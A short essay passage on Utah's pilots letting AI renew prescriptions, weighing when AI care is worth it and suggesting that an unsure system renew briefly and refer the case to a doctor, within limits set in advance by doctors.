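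Supporters of Utah's pilots make this argument about medicine. Luis Wenus, who runs Nolla Health, says that AI matters most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. The argument is fairly weak for mild acne, which can usually wait for an appointment. It is stronger for Doctronic's patients, because someone who runs out of blood pressure medicine and cannot reach a doctor could have a stroke. Keeping options open is normally a reason to wait, but that reason disappears if the patient loses options by waiting.

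An agent that is unsure may be able to take a more limited action. Doctronic can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If its system were unsure about a stable patient's overdue blood test, it could renew for 30 days and ask a doctor to review the case. The patient would keep taking the medicine, and the doctor would have a month to correct a mistake. Some drugs can do serious harm within days, so doctors would have to decide beforehand which prescriptions the system could renew this way.
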